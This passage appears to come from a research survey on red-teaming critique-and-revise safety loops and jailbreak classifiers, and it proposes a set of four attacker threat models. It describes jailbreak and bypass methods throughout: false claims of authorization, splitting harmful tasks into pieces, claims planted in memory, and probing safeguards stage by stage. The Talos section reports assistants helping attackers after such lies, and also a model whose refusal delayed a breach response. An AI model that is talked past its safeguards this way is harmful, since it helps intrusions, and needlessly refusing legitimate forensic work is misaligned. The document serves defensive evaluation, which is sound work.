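| Detect harmful prompts | Any polynomial-time filter | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Detect harmful answers | Polynomial-time, even if slower than the model | Hides harm that takes even longer to recognize | Time-lock puzzles exist |
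| Rewrite prompts to make them safe | Efficient filters making a permitted class of edits | Responds to a hidden watermark | A watermark can survive those edits |

These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that anyone has deployed one. Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. That argument is fair for a regulator or a customer, but weaker for a developer who trained the model and has some idea of how it behaves. Still, nobody can yet interpret a large network well enough to rule out hidden behavior.

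The first result doesn't apply when the critic is the same model as the drafter, because the critic then has as much computing power as the model it checks. The result on harmful answers covers powerful critics, but only when the harm is hard to see in the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that harmful answers are easy to filter if they are easy to recognize.

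### Do the assumptions survive 2026?

The puzzle above relies on $n$ being hard to factor, because a filter that could factor it quickly could take the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so we can't tell from the announcement whether this puzzle is affected.

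If it is, the proof might be repaired. Researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems instead of factoring. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards also rely on lattice problems, and the announcement describes those standards as unaffected. However, Ball and colleagues proved their 2025 theorem only for the factoring-based puzzle and left open whether it extends to others. The 2026 version states the result for time-lock puzzles in general and adds the assumption that one-way functions exist, but its detailed construction still uses factoring.

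OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 has less bearing on these results. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Ball and colleagues don't assume it, and *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* derives one-way functions from it only under further conditions. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but don't run in polynomial time, so they don't show that one-way functions are impossible. Even if an assumption failed, that would only remove a proof that filters can't work, without providing a filter that does.

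### Where a defense loop could carry a guarantee

A designer could place erase-and-check in front of a critique-and-revise loop. If erase-and-check detects a harmful request, it would be guaranteed to also reject that request when an attacker adds a limited number of tokens. If the loop can use tools, code outside the loop could restrict its actions, as in Shkolnikov's system. Both guarantees would hold even if the critique were wrong.

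The critique is much harder to certify. Smoothing counts votes for a few fixed labels, but a critique is free text. A critic that answered only "safe" or "harmful" would remove that difficulty, but the critic also reads the draft, which can change entirely when the attacker adds one token to the prompt. A limit on changes to the prompt therefore puts no useful limit on changes to the critic's input. Even a correct critique doesn't guarantee a safe revision, because the model may not follow it.

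More rounds don't help with this. Shkolnikov argues that a model's check on its own work is just another sample from the same model, and that a loop of such checks stops when its budget runs out, whether or not the answer is correct.

In principle, a designer could certify the whole loop by treating it as the classifier $f$, running it on many randomly altered copies of the prompt, having a judge label each final answer, and taking the majority label. The closest published work may be *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which adds a repair stage to smoothing and gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general. For a critique-and-revise loop, such a certificate would cover only limited changes to the prompt and would depend on the judge labeling answers correctly. With 100 copies and three calls per loop, answering one request would also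 take 300 model calls, plus the judge's.

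## Deployed systems and real attackers

A company that answers millions of requests a day can't make 300 model calls for each one. The safeguards around commercial models are therefore mostly small classifiers, which block an answer instead of rewriting it. They play the same role as the critic in a defense loop, and many more people have attacked them than have attacked any published critique-and-revise loop.

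### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first system had one classifier that read the user's prompt and another that read the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of attacks by people. In the first, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for a prize of up to $15,000. To win, they needed a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

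An improved version refused far fewer requests. It cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day exercise would have missed the four participants who did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

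Two conditions made the demonstration easier to beat than a real service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the answer out to learn this. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. However, a real attacker would have no deadline.

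Later attacks exposed a weakness in the design. Participants got the model to write answers that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. They also scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so that the prompt classifier missed it. Two of these disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

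Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation. To reduce computation, they first had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal signals. The table compares the four systems under attack by bounty hunters. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

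| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The last system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so it didn't get its results by blocking everything.

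The ranking among the three newer systems is much less certain than it looks in the table. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. That is reasonable evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. It could also be a reason to show the critic the prompt in a defense loop, although Brown and colleagues found that doing so gives the attacker a more direct way to reach the critic.

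### What a bounty leaves out

No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table is therefore accurate for the bounty's participants, but it does not mean the system had no universal jailbreaks. For the final system, the paper reports 1,736 hours of attacks and one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours, but no comparable attempt by outside experts.

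Query counts and hours don't reliably measure how hard people tried. The 198,000 queries against the final system average almost two a minute, so participants probably sent many of them by script. A few hours from one expert might test a system better than thousands of such queries. Participants also reached the systems through an ordinary programming interface, which tests what a determined outsider can do but gives little evidence about attackers who have a copy of the classifier to practice on.

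The prize rules affect the results too. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the first bounty's goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. The table partly addresses this objection by counting attacks that answer six or more questions. But for the last two systems, Anthropic raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for less complete ones, so participants had less reason to develop and report partial attacks. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring rubrics, which would have made attacks easier.

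A bounty is most useful when someone wins it, because the developer can then study the winning attack and train against it. Anthropic also learned from these exercises that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked. If nobody wins, the developer still learns roughly how much effort of a certain kind was not enough to break the defense.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

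OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software. Its safeguards include training to refuse, classifiers that read the model's internal signals, a reasoning model that reviews suspicious conversations, and bans for users who repeatedly cause concern.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first reports tests of the model without the outer layers. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyberattacks, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to beat earlier models, and Jain and colleagues found that such attacks often fail on a different model. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used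 to produce Astra's training data, so simple memorization can't explain the results on that half.

Gray Swan replayed 1,810 prompt injection attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026 and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra succeeded on 0.21% of queries. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so retries alone don't explain the difference. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist, even though they weren't written for Astra.

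OpenAI also attacked the whole system, using automated attackers that had access to information outsiders lack: the model's private reasoning and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The card doesn't include the number of these jailbreaks or how long each took to find, so readers can't estimate how much harder the next one will be to find.

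Four outside companies then tested the system with gray-box access that showed them which layer had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much it damages the model's abilities. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary bounty would provide, because feedback from each layer lets testers work on one obstacle at a time. But the card doesn't report how many hours these companies spent or how many attempts they made. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

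The safeguards also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that the protected Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned before the launch that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

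### Outside tests

Developers choose what to publish about their own systems, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025 in an ongoing program, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The institute has also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. It worked with the developer in both cases, which gives testers better access, but the public often gets little detail.

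FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, publishes comparisons that name the models. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, through DeepSeek's official interface. The model refused every direct harmful request. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The simplest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked every time unchanged. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Opus 4 under the disguises that Anthropic studied.

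The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looked much safer when the cloud company Ubicloud ran a standard benchmark of established jailbreak tests on it, scoring 93.5 out of 100. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the benchmark wouldn't have known that a public jailbreak defeated the model completely. Replaying old attacks can be a severe test if the collection includes one that works on the model.

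DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone running such a copy can leave out a critique-and-revise loop or any other inference-time defense.

In July, FAR.AI put a price on attacks against four commercial models. It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques automatically, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates:

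| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is surprising because OpenAI reported that the same model without its outer safeguards refused as few as 5.8% of jailbreaks. The attacks differed, but the contrast suggests that most of the protection came from the outer safeguards. This is encouraging for inference-time defenses, and it means that testing the bare model can badly underestimate the security of a deployed system.

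FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort and doesn't learn from failure. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The nonprofit also held back some of its attacks, and it describes the leaderboard as a minimum standard that doesn't certify any model as secure. The prices are most useful for comparing models under one kind of attack. They also show a limit on what a single developer can achieve, since someone Claude refuses can try Grok for $58.

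### What attackers typed

All these tests used people or programs that had been asked to attack. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of people who had attacked for their own reasons. It draws on prompt logs and other files left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

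Most of the time, users claimed to have permission, saying they owned the target or describing the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, and the model usually complied. Some split a harmful project into pieces that each looked harmless. One stored a general claim of authorization in the assistant's memory, so that it applied to every later session. The researchers found no elaborate encodings or other sophisticated tricks.

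Models sometimes refused, with mixed results. One user with little programming knowledge was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked television devices. The model objected only after it had delivered the basic tool, but its objections then made the tool slow and difficult to repair. Another user was refused help finding flaws in Telegram apps, switched to a model without safety training, and then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. In a third case, a model correctly described a bulk email scheme as close to phishing. It dropped this assessment when the sender claimed that the recipients were old customers, and invented an explanation for contrary evidence.

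A critique-and-revise loop wouldn't solve the problem in that last case by itself, because the critic reads the same conversation and can't find out, however many rounds it runs, whether the user really owns a server or a mailing list. OpenAI checks outside the conversation, by giving vetted security workers a less restricted version of its models. On tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% for ordinary users and 92% for those in the program. This gap makes a vetted account worth stealing, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

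Splitting up a task causes similar trouble for a critic that sees one answer at a time. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divides an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which has the full plan. Its operators broke into several organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign of refusals.

### How much the logs can tell

One reading of the study is that defenses can be worthwhile even if they fail against expert attacks. If most criminals use plain lies, simple defenses such as requesting evidence or checking for contradictions could stop some harm. The logs partly support this. In several conversations with apparent novices, the model requested proof of authorization before testing a company's systems, and it kept to some limits even when the user insisted. But these checks were inconsistent, and users sometimes got past them by repeating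 that the work was for a bug bounty.

Cisco Talos got its logs from people who had left their files exposed on the internet, and these people are probably less careful than average and perhaps less skilled. Someone with a better jailbreak may also be better at hiding it. The sample could also be biased the other way, because a person who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to find. Cisco Talos doesn't state how many logs it read or how often models refused, and it couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security testers. Its cases show that simple claims can work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

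They also don't show that attackers are incapable of anything more sophisticated. People who get what they want with a plain lie have no reason to try harder until a defense blocks it. Even then, they wouldn't need much skill to respond. The DeepSeek jailbreak needed no expertise once its author had posted it, and FAR.AI found the building blocks of some working attacks on public forums after about fifteen minutes of searching. Anthropic takes the reuse of public attacks seriously enough to accept reports of universal jailbreaks already circulating on social media, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

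The logs also come almost entirely from computer security and fraud, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. A claim of permission matters there, whereas Anthropic's classifiers should block a request for help making a nerve agent whoever is asking. So the success of plain lies in the Talos cases is weak evidence about weapons classifiers, and those classifiers' good results are equally weak evidence about safeguards against hacking.

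Making models more suspicious of such claims would also affect defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face in which the company's main cloud model refused to analyze the forensic data, delaying the response.

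## Which attackers a test should assume

The people in the Talos logs mostly typed plain lies, while OpenAI's own attackers could read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning. Someone testing a critique-and-revise loop has to choose an attacker somewhere between these two. They also have to specify what the attacker knows about the loop, because that knowledge has at least ten parts.

### Ten things an attacker might have

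| Item | Use to an attacker | Can the defender withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the loop | Shows that an attack must survive criticism and rewriting | Not for long |
| Critic's prompt | Shows which faults the critic looks for | Partly, since attackers can guess or extract it |
| Safety rule | Shows where the critic draws the line | Partly, since published policies often resemble it |
| Number of rounds | Shows how many critiques an attack must survive | Poorly, since response times give clues |
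| Weights | Allow gradient searches and private practice | Only if the model isn't public |
| Random draws | Would show in advance which attempt will work | Yes, if they are fresh each time |
| Stored state, such as a learned rule | Reading it shows the current defense, and writing to it changes the defense | Depends on whose conversations feed it |
| Visible critique | Explains why an attempt failed | Yes |
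| Stage of refusal | Shows which part to work on next | Yes, with some effort |
| Queries allowed | Set the amount of trial and error | Limits and bans raise the price |

A tester who can grant or withhold each of the ten items can define $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different attackers, but the usual terms distinguish only three kinds.

One of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for relying on a secret is that it is easy to replace after a leak, and some of these secrets are easier to replace than others. A designer can rewrite a one-sentence safety rule in a minute. *AlcaTRAz* uses a rule that inserts punctuation into the user's prompt. Its designers found the rule by searching through about 5,000 candidates and applied it to 33 models. If the rule leaked, all 33 would be exposed until another search had finished.

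If a loop adds a round only when the critic objects, the number of rounds is hard to hide because each one delays the answer. A user who gets a slow answer can guess that the critic objected, even without seeing a critique.

### How published taxonomies divide this up

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the most official attempt at a shared vocabulary, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models it lists four goals: disrupting the service, making the model misbehave, extracting private information, and getting help that the model's owner has restricted. The capabilities are control over training data, the model's parameters or documents the model will read, and the ability to send queries. Query access varies, because some services let users adjust the sampling or see the probabilities behind an answer.

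Separating what attackers can do from what they know is useful for loops with stored state, because a user whose conversations change the safety rule has some control over the defense even if they can't read the rule.

NIST's three grades of attacker knowledge are less helpful because they class adaptive attacks as white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. An attacker can know the defense well without having the model's weights. Knowledge of MELON's design raised one attack's success rate from 76% to 95%, and that attack rewrote text without using gradients.

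Papers on individual defenses tend to specify only the attacker details relevant to that defense. *AlcaTRAz* grades attackers by how much they know about its rule. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* separates an ordinary user from an "adaptive query adversary", who sends many queries and learns from the replies, and matches this adversary with defenses such as throttling and randomization. *DoubtProbe* (2026) assumes that attackers see the final outcome of its multi-step defense but none of the intermediate results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, distinguishes only between black-box and white-box attackers, although its black-box attacker may also practice on substitute models.

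*AISA* (2026) assumes an attacker with a mix of white-box and black-box access. The attacker has full access to local models and can optimize prompts on them, but can only send prompts to the real target.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) is the most explicit about what its attacker knows. JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal signals, and the paper gives its attacker the calibration data, the directions the detector measures and the thresholds that trigger it. However, the attacker may only add a string to the end of the prompt, which leaves few ways to use that knowledge.

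### Separability and opacity

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) offers the taxonomy that best fits a defense with several parts. The paper studies pipelines in which one classifier checks the request, a model answers it, and another classifier checks the answer. Its taxonomy has two axes.

Separability is the degree to which an attacker can test the parts of a defense pipeline one at a time. With separable access, the attacker can run each part alone. With semi-separable access, every query must go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which part stopped it. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only the overall result.

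Opacity describes how much an attacker can see of each part of the system. A black-box classifier returns only a yes or no, and a black-box model returns only text. White-box access also lets the attacker see the scores and compute gradients.

With semi-separable, black-box access, an attack that targeted the defense's parts one at a time succeeded on 71% of a set of requests about weapons, while the best non-adaptive attack succeeded on none. This kind of access was realistic at the time, because Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which part had blocked a query, and McKenzie and colleagues could infer the same for GPT-5 from indirect clues.

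An attacker can also have different kinds of access to a copy and to the real system. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues had full access to a substitute pipeline built on a different model and transferred the attack to the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. They describe the target as inseparable, but to save time they chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the target's individual parts. An attacker without that shortcut might have succeeded less often or needed more attempts.

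The two axes cover the weights, the visible critique and the stage of refusal, but random draws, stored state and query limits need separate entries. Rewriting an answer also reveals more than blocking it, because the attacker sees a whole revised text instead of the one bit that a blocking classifier reveals. An attacker who has an unprotected copy of the drafting model can compare its answers with the revised ones and get some idea of what the critic removed. A critique-and-revise loop can therefore leak information about its critic even when nobody can query the critic separately.

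### The case for full access

The best argument for white-box testing is that it doesn't depend on anyone keeping the defense secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) placed secrets in models' prompts and had an attacker learn from each round of replies. Every defense that relied on the model to protect the secrets failed. The only defense that held used ordinary software to scan each answer for the secrets before delivery.

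A scanner like that could also protect a critic's prompt, but a prompt is harder to guard than a password because a paraphrase is almost as useful to the attacker as the exact wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes replacing the written prompt with numerical inputs that have the same effect on the model. This might work for a critic, though the designer could no longer check the instruction by reading it.

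Many critics also have public weights. Gallego's loops and most other published loops use open models, so an attacker can download the same critic and practice on it without querying the provider. *Claudini* shows that access to the weights can help an attacker a lot, using automatically written attacks on an open safety classifier.

The third argument is that a white-box result covers weaker attackers. If all attackers have the same goals, budget and freedom to change the input, the true risks obey

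$$
R_{\text{black}} \le R_{\text{gray}} \le R_{\text{white}}.
$$

This inequality is correct, but people often apply it to the rate a test measures, $R_T$, which is at most $R_{\text{white}}$ and has no fixed relation to $R_{\text{black}}$. Suppose the true risk is 70% from white-box attackers and 40% from black-box ones, and the tester's gradient search stalls at 15%. That 15% is not an upper bound on either risk. The bound can also fail under the JBShield threat model, because an attacker who may only add a suffix can't do everything an ordinary user can do by rewording the request.

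A test should give the white-box attacker every black-box method as well, because techniques that work with little access still work with more. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same fact to argue for black-box testing.

### The case for a realistic outsider

Supporters of gray-box tests can reply that no real attacker fits the assumption of full access to the whole loop, since an attacker who has the drafting model's weights can run the model without the loop. McKenzie and colleagues make this point about their own strongest threat model. They keep that model mainly because attackers may have full access to some other pipeline and apply what they learn there to the target. A provider with a private model could reasonably ask why it should reject a defense because of an attacker who wouldn't need to break it.

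Providers also control the number of attempts. The best evidence on this is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. The only feedback its automated attack received was whether the system had flagged each query. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after 660,000 queries costing $330, and against GPT-5's input classifier after 800,000 queries costing $210. Anthropic and OpenAI both replicated the attack.

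Both sides can cite this result. Hiding the weights and scores did not stop the attack, and the computing cost little. But the method took months to develop, relied on a human-discovered jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, and ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. If half the queries had been flagged and the provider had closed each account after 20 flags, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers would have used up 16,500 accounts.

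Access to weights also helps an attacker less if gradient attacks on text are as unreliable as Nasr and colleagues consider them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, often through personas or long conversations that are hard to express as a formula. *Claudini* has weakened this argument for classifiers, where the attacker has a short, known output to aim for. The argument remains stronger for a loop, where the attacker has to influence a free-text critique and then a revision.

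The last argument concerns what criminals do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites them when it says there is no concrete evidence that an intruder has done so. The Talos logs are consistent with this. Evidence from intrusion detection is fairly weak evidence about chatbots, though, because outsiders usually can't query a company's detector, whereas anyone can query a chatbot repeatedly.

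### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement disappears once testers state what a test is for. Rando and colleagues separate research on real-world vulnerabilities from research aimed at scientific understanding, and ask authors to declare which they are doing. If a designer claims that criticism and rewriting stop jailbreaks, the claim is about a mechanism, and attackers with full access should test it. A company's claim that its customers can't obtain weapons instructions is about a service, including its account checks and bans, so neither test can replace the other. The company's result also goes out of date sooner, because providers change their systems without announcing it.

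A remaining factual question is how much an attacker loses when the defender withholds information. If the attacker loses nearly everything, white-box results understate the security of deployed systems. If the attacker loses only a little time, gray-box results overstate it.

The evidence so far suggests that limiting attackers' access makes attacks take much more effort but doesn't reliably prevent them. The success rate of McKenzie and colleagues' attack fell by about half when they had to develop it on a substitute and transfer it to the target. Davies and colleagues succeeded with only one bit of feedback per query, but needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Athalye and colleagues would give a defense little credit for the extra effort alone, since they don't consider it more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. However, a ban does more than delay attackers, because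 they must find another account and may attract an investigation.

Nobody appears to have published a strong adaptive attack on a service that was enforcing its bans. That experiment would do more to settle the argument than another successful white-box attack. NIST warns that motivated, well-resourced attackers trying to copy a model through its answers can get around similar measures, such as query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

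Randomness is a second gap. Davies and colleagues did not test highly random classifiers, and every critique-and-revise loop that samples its text is random. An attacker comparing two prompts, with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, needs roughly

$$
n \approx \frac{8\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

tries of each to tell reliably which is better. (The 8 comes from the usual statistical standards of 5% false alarms and 80% power.) For probabilities of 10% and 15%, that is about 700 tries each. A search can tolerate some wrong comparisons, so the real cost would be lower, but random draws could make limits on queries much more effective. They protect least against an attacker who practices on a private copy, where tries are unlimited.

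### A minimum set of four attackers

No standards body or research community has agreed on which attackers a test of a critique-and-revise loop must include. The set proposed below is meant to cover the disagreements above with as few tests as possible.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Feedback | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware searcher | Nothing about the loop | Final answers | 800 queries per goal | A control that shows what knowledge of the loop adds |
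| Informed outsider | Design, critic's prompt, safety rule and number of rounds | Final answers and response times | 800 queries per goal, by software and by people | Estimates the risk from capable users |
| Rehearsing outsider | The same, plus the weights of any public part | Everything on a private copy, final answers on the real loop | About $1,000 of computing on the copy, then 40 queries per goal | Shows whether practice elsewhere defeats secrecy, query limits and bans |
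| Full-access tester | Everything except fresh random draws | Every draft, critique and revision | At least as much as the others, continuing until success stops rising | Looks for the worst weaknesses of the mechanism |

The budgets come from published attacks and should rise as attacks improve. The 800 queries match the limit Nasr and colleagues set for their search. McKenzie and colleagues spent around $1,000 on computing for their main attack and $30 for the transferred one, not counting earlier trials to find good settings. They then sent up to 40 queries per request to the target.

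The first attacker, who searches without knowing about the defense, is the easiest to object to. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such attackers. Carlini and Wagner included one in their 2017 study of detectors, and the later guide records their regret at not making its limited purpose clear. This attacker is in the set only as a comparison, and its failure is not evidence of security.

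The informed outsider knows the critic's prompt and the rule even if the provider hasn't published them. This assumption saves the tester from guessing how well the provider keeps secrets. It is also close to the minimum Athalye and colleagues consider reasonable, which is knowledge of the architecture and training method plus the ability to send queries. People taking this role should know about the loop before they start, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

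The rehearsing outsider is the attacker that loop designers most often leave out. Query limits and bans mostly don't stop someone from practicing away from the deployed system. If the loop is built entirely from public models, this attacker is nearly the same as the full-access tester, so one test can cover both.

The full-access tester follows the standard that Croce and colleagues set for image defenses. It has access to all the weights, including those of any helper models, but not to the state of the random number generator. Testing against all four attackers is a lot of work for a small research group. A group proposing a new loop could begin with the full-access tester and the unaware searcher and leave the two outsiders to whoever deploys the loop, but it should then make no claims about deployed services.

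### The set applied to one loop

Suppose a company runs a chemistry tutor for students. A private model drafts each answer, and an open model with eight billion parameters critiques the draft against a one-paragraph rule about dangerous substances. The private model then revises the answer, and the loop repeats once. Students see only the final revision. The company closes an account after the critic raises 20 serious objections.

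The company picks 100 harmful goals. Each query takes five model calls (a draft, two critiques and two revisions), so the informed outsider's full budget of 800 queries per goal comes to 400,000 calls. Suppose the four attackers get these results:

| Attacker | Goals achieved, original critic | Goals achieved, privately trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware searcher | 9 | 8 |
| Informed outsider | 20 | 19 |
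| Rehearsing outsider | 34 | 15 |
| Full-access tester | 61 | 60 |

With the original critic, a test that used only the unaware searcher would have missed more than half of what an informed user could do. The rehearsing outsider does even better with a twentieth of the queries, because anyone can download the critic.

The company then replaces the critic with one it trained on private data, as McKenzie and colleagues advise. The rehearsing outsider now achieves only 15 goals, while the full-access tester does about as well as before. The new critic is harder to practice on but not noticeably harder to fool, so the improvement depends on its weights staying private.

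Suppose the full-access tester had achieved only 12 goals against the original critic. The informed outsider achieved 20, and the tester could have sent the same prompts, so a result of only 12 would be evidence that the tester's attack was faulty. Athalye and colleagues used the same check on image defenses.

The company can estimate the effect of bans from a single test by letting the attackers continue after 20 objections and recording when it would have closed each account. If 12 of the informed outsider's 20 successes came before that point, bans would have stopped the other eight, at least for someone with one account. This estimate could understate the risk, because an attacker who feared a ban would take more care to avoid objections.

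### Hidden critiques, rotating prompts and changing rules

A provider that hides its critiques should still show them to the full-access tester, who needs them to find weaknesses, but not to the two outsiders on the real loop. The tester can check whether hiding them helps by running the informed outsider again with the critiques visible. Bayoumi and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of hiding them may be small. Any critiques or drafts that the interface displays count as part of the answer, as exposed reasoning does.

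Defenders also have reason to hide which stage refused a query. McKenzie and colleagues suggest making all refusals look alike and running every query through all the stages, so that attackers can't infer the stage from the response time. In a critique-and-revise loop, that means always running the same number of rounds, which makes harmless answers slower and gives the critic more chances to weaken them.

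Some designers may want to rotate the critic's prompt. Carlini and colleagues' treatment of randomness suggests how to test this: the attacker knows the list of prompts and the schedule, but not which prompt comes next. The schedule can matter more than the prompts. Let an attack succeed with probability $s_j$ against prompt $j$, with $m$ prompts in all and an average success rate of $\bar{s}$. Over $K$ independent tries in one day, the chance of at least one success is

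$$
1-(1-\bar{s})^K \ \text{ with a fresh prompt each time,} \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-s_j)^K\Big] \ \text{ with one random prompt all day.}
$$

An attack might always beat one of a defense's four prompts and never beat the others. If the defense picks a prompt at random for each query, at least one of ten tries succeeds 94% of the time. If it picks one at random each day, that falls to 25% for ten tries on the same day. Daily rotation looks much safer against this attack, but it also gives the attacker a day to adapt to a single prompt. A search that runs for the whole day would show which effect is larger. The full-access tester should also look for one input that beats all four prompts.

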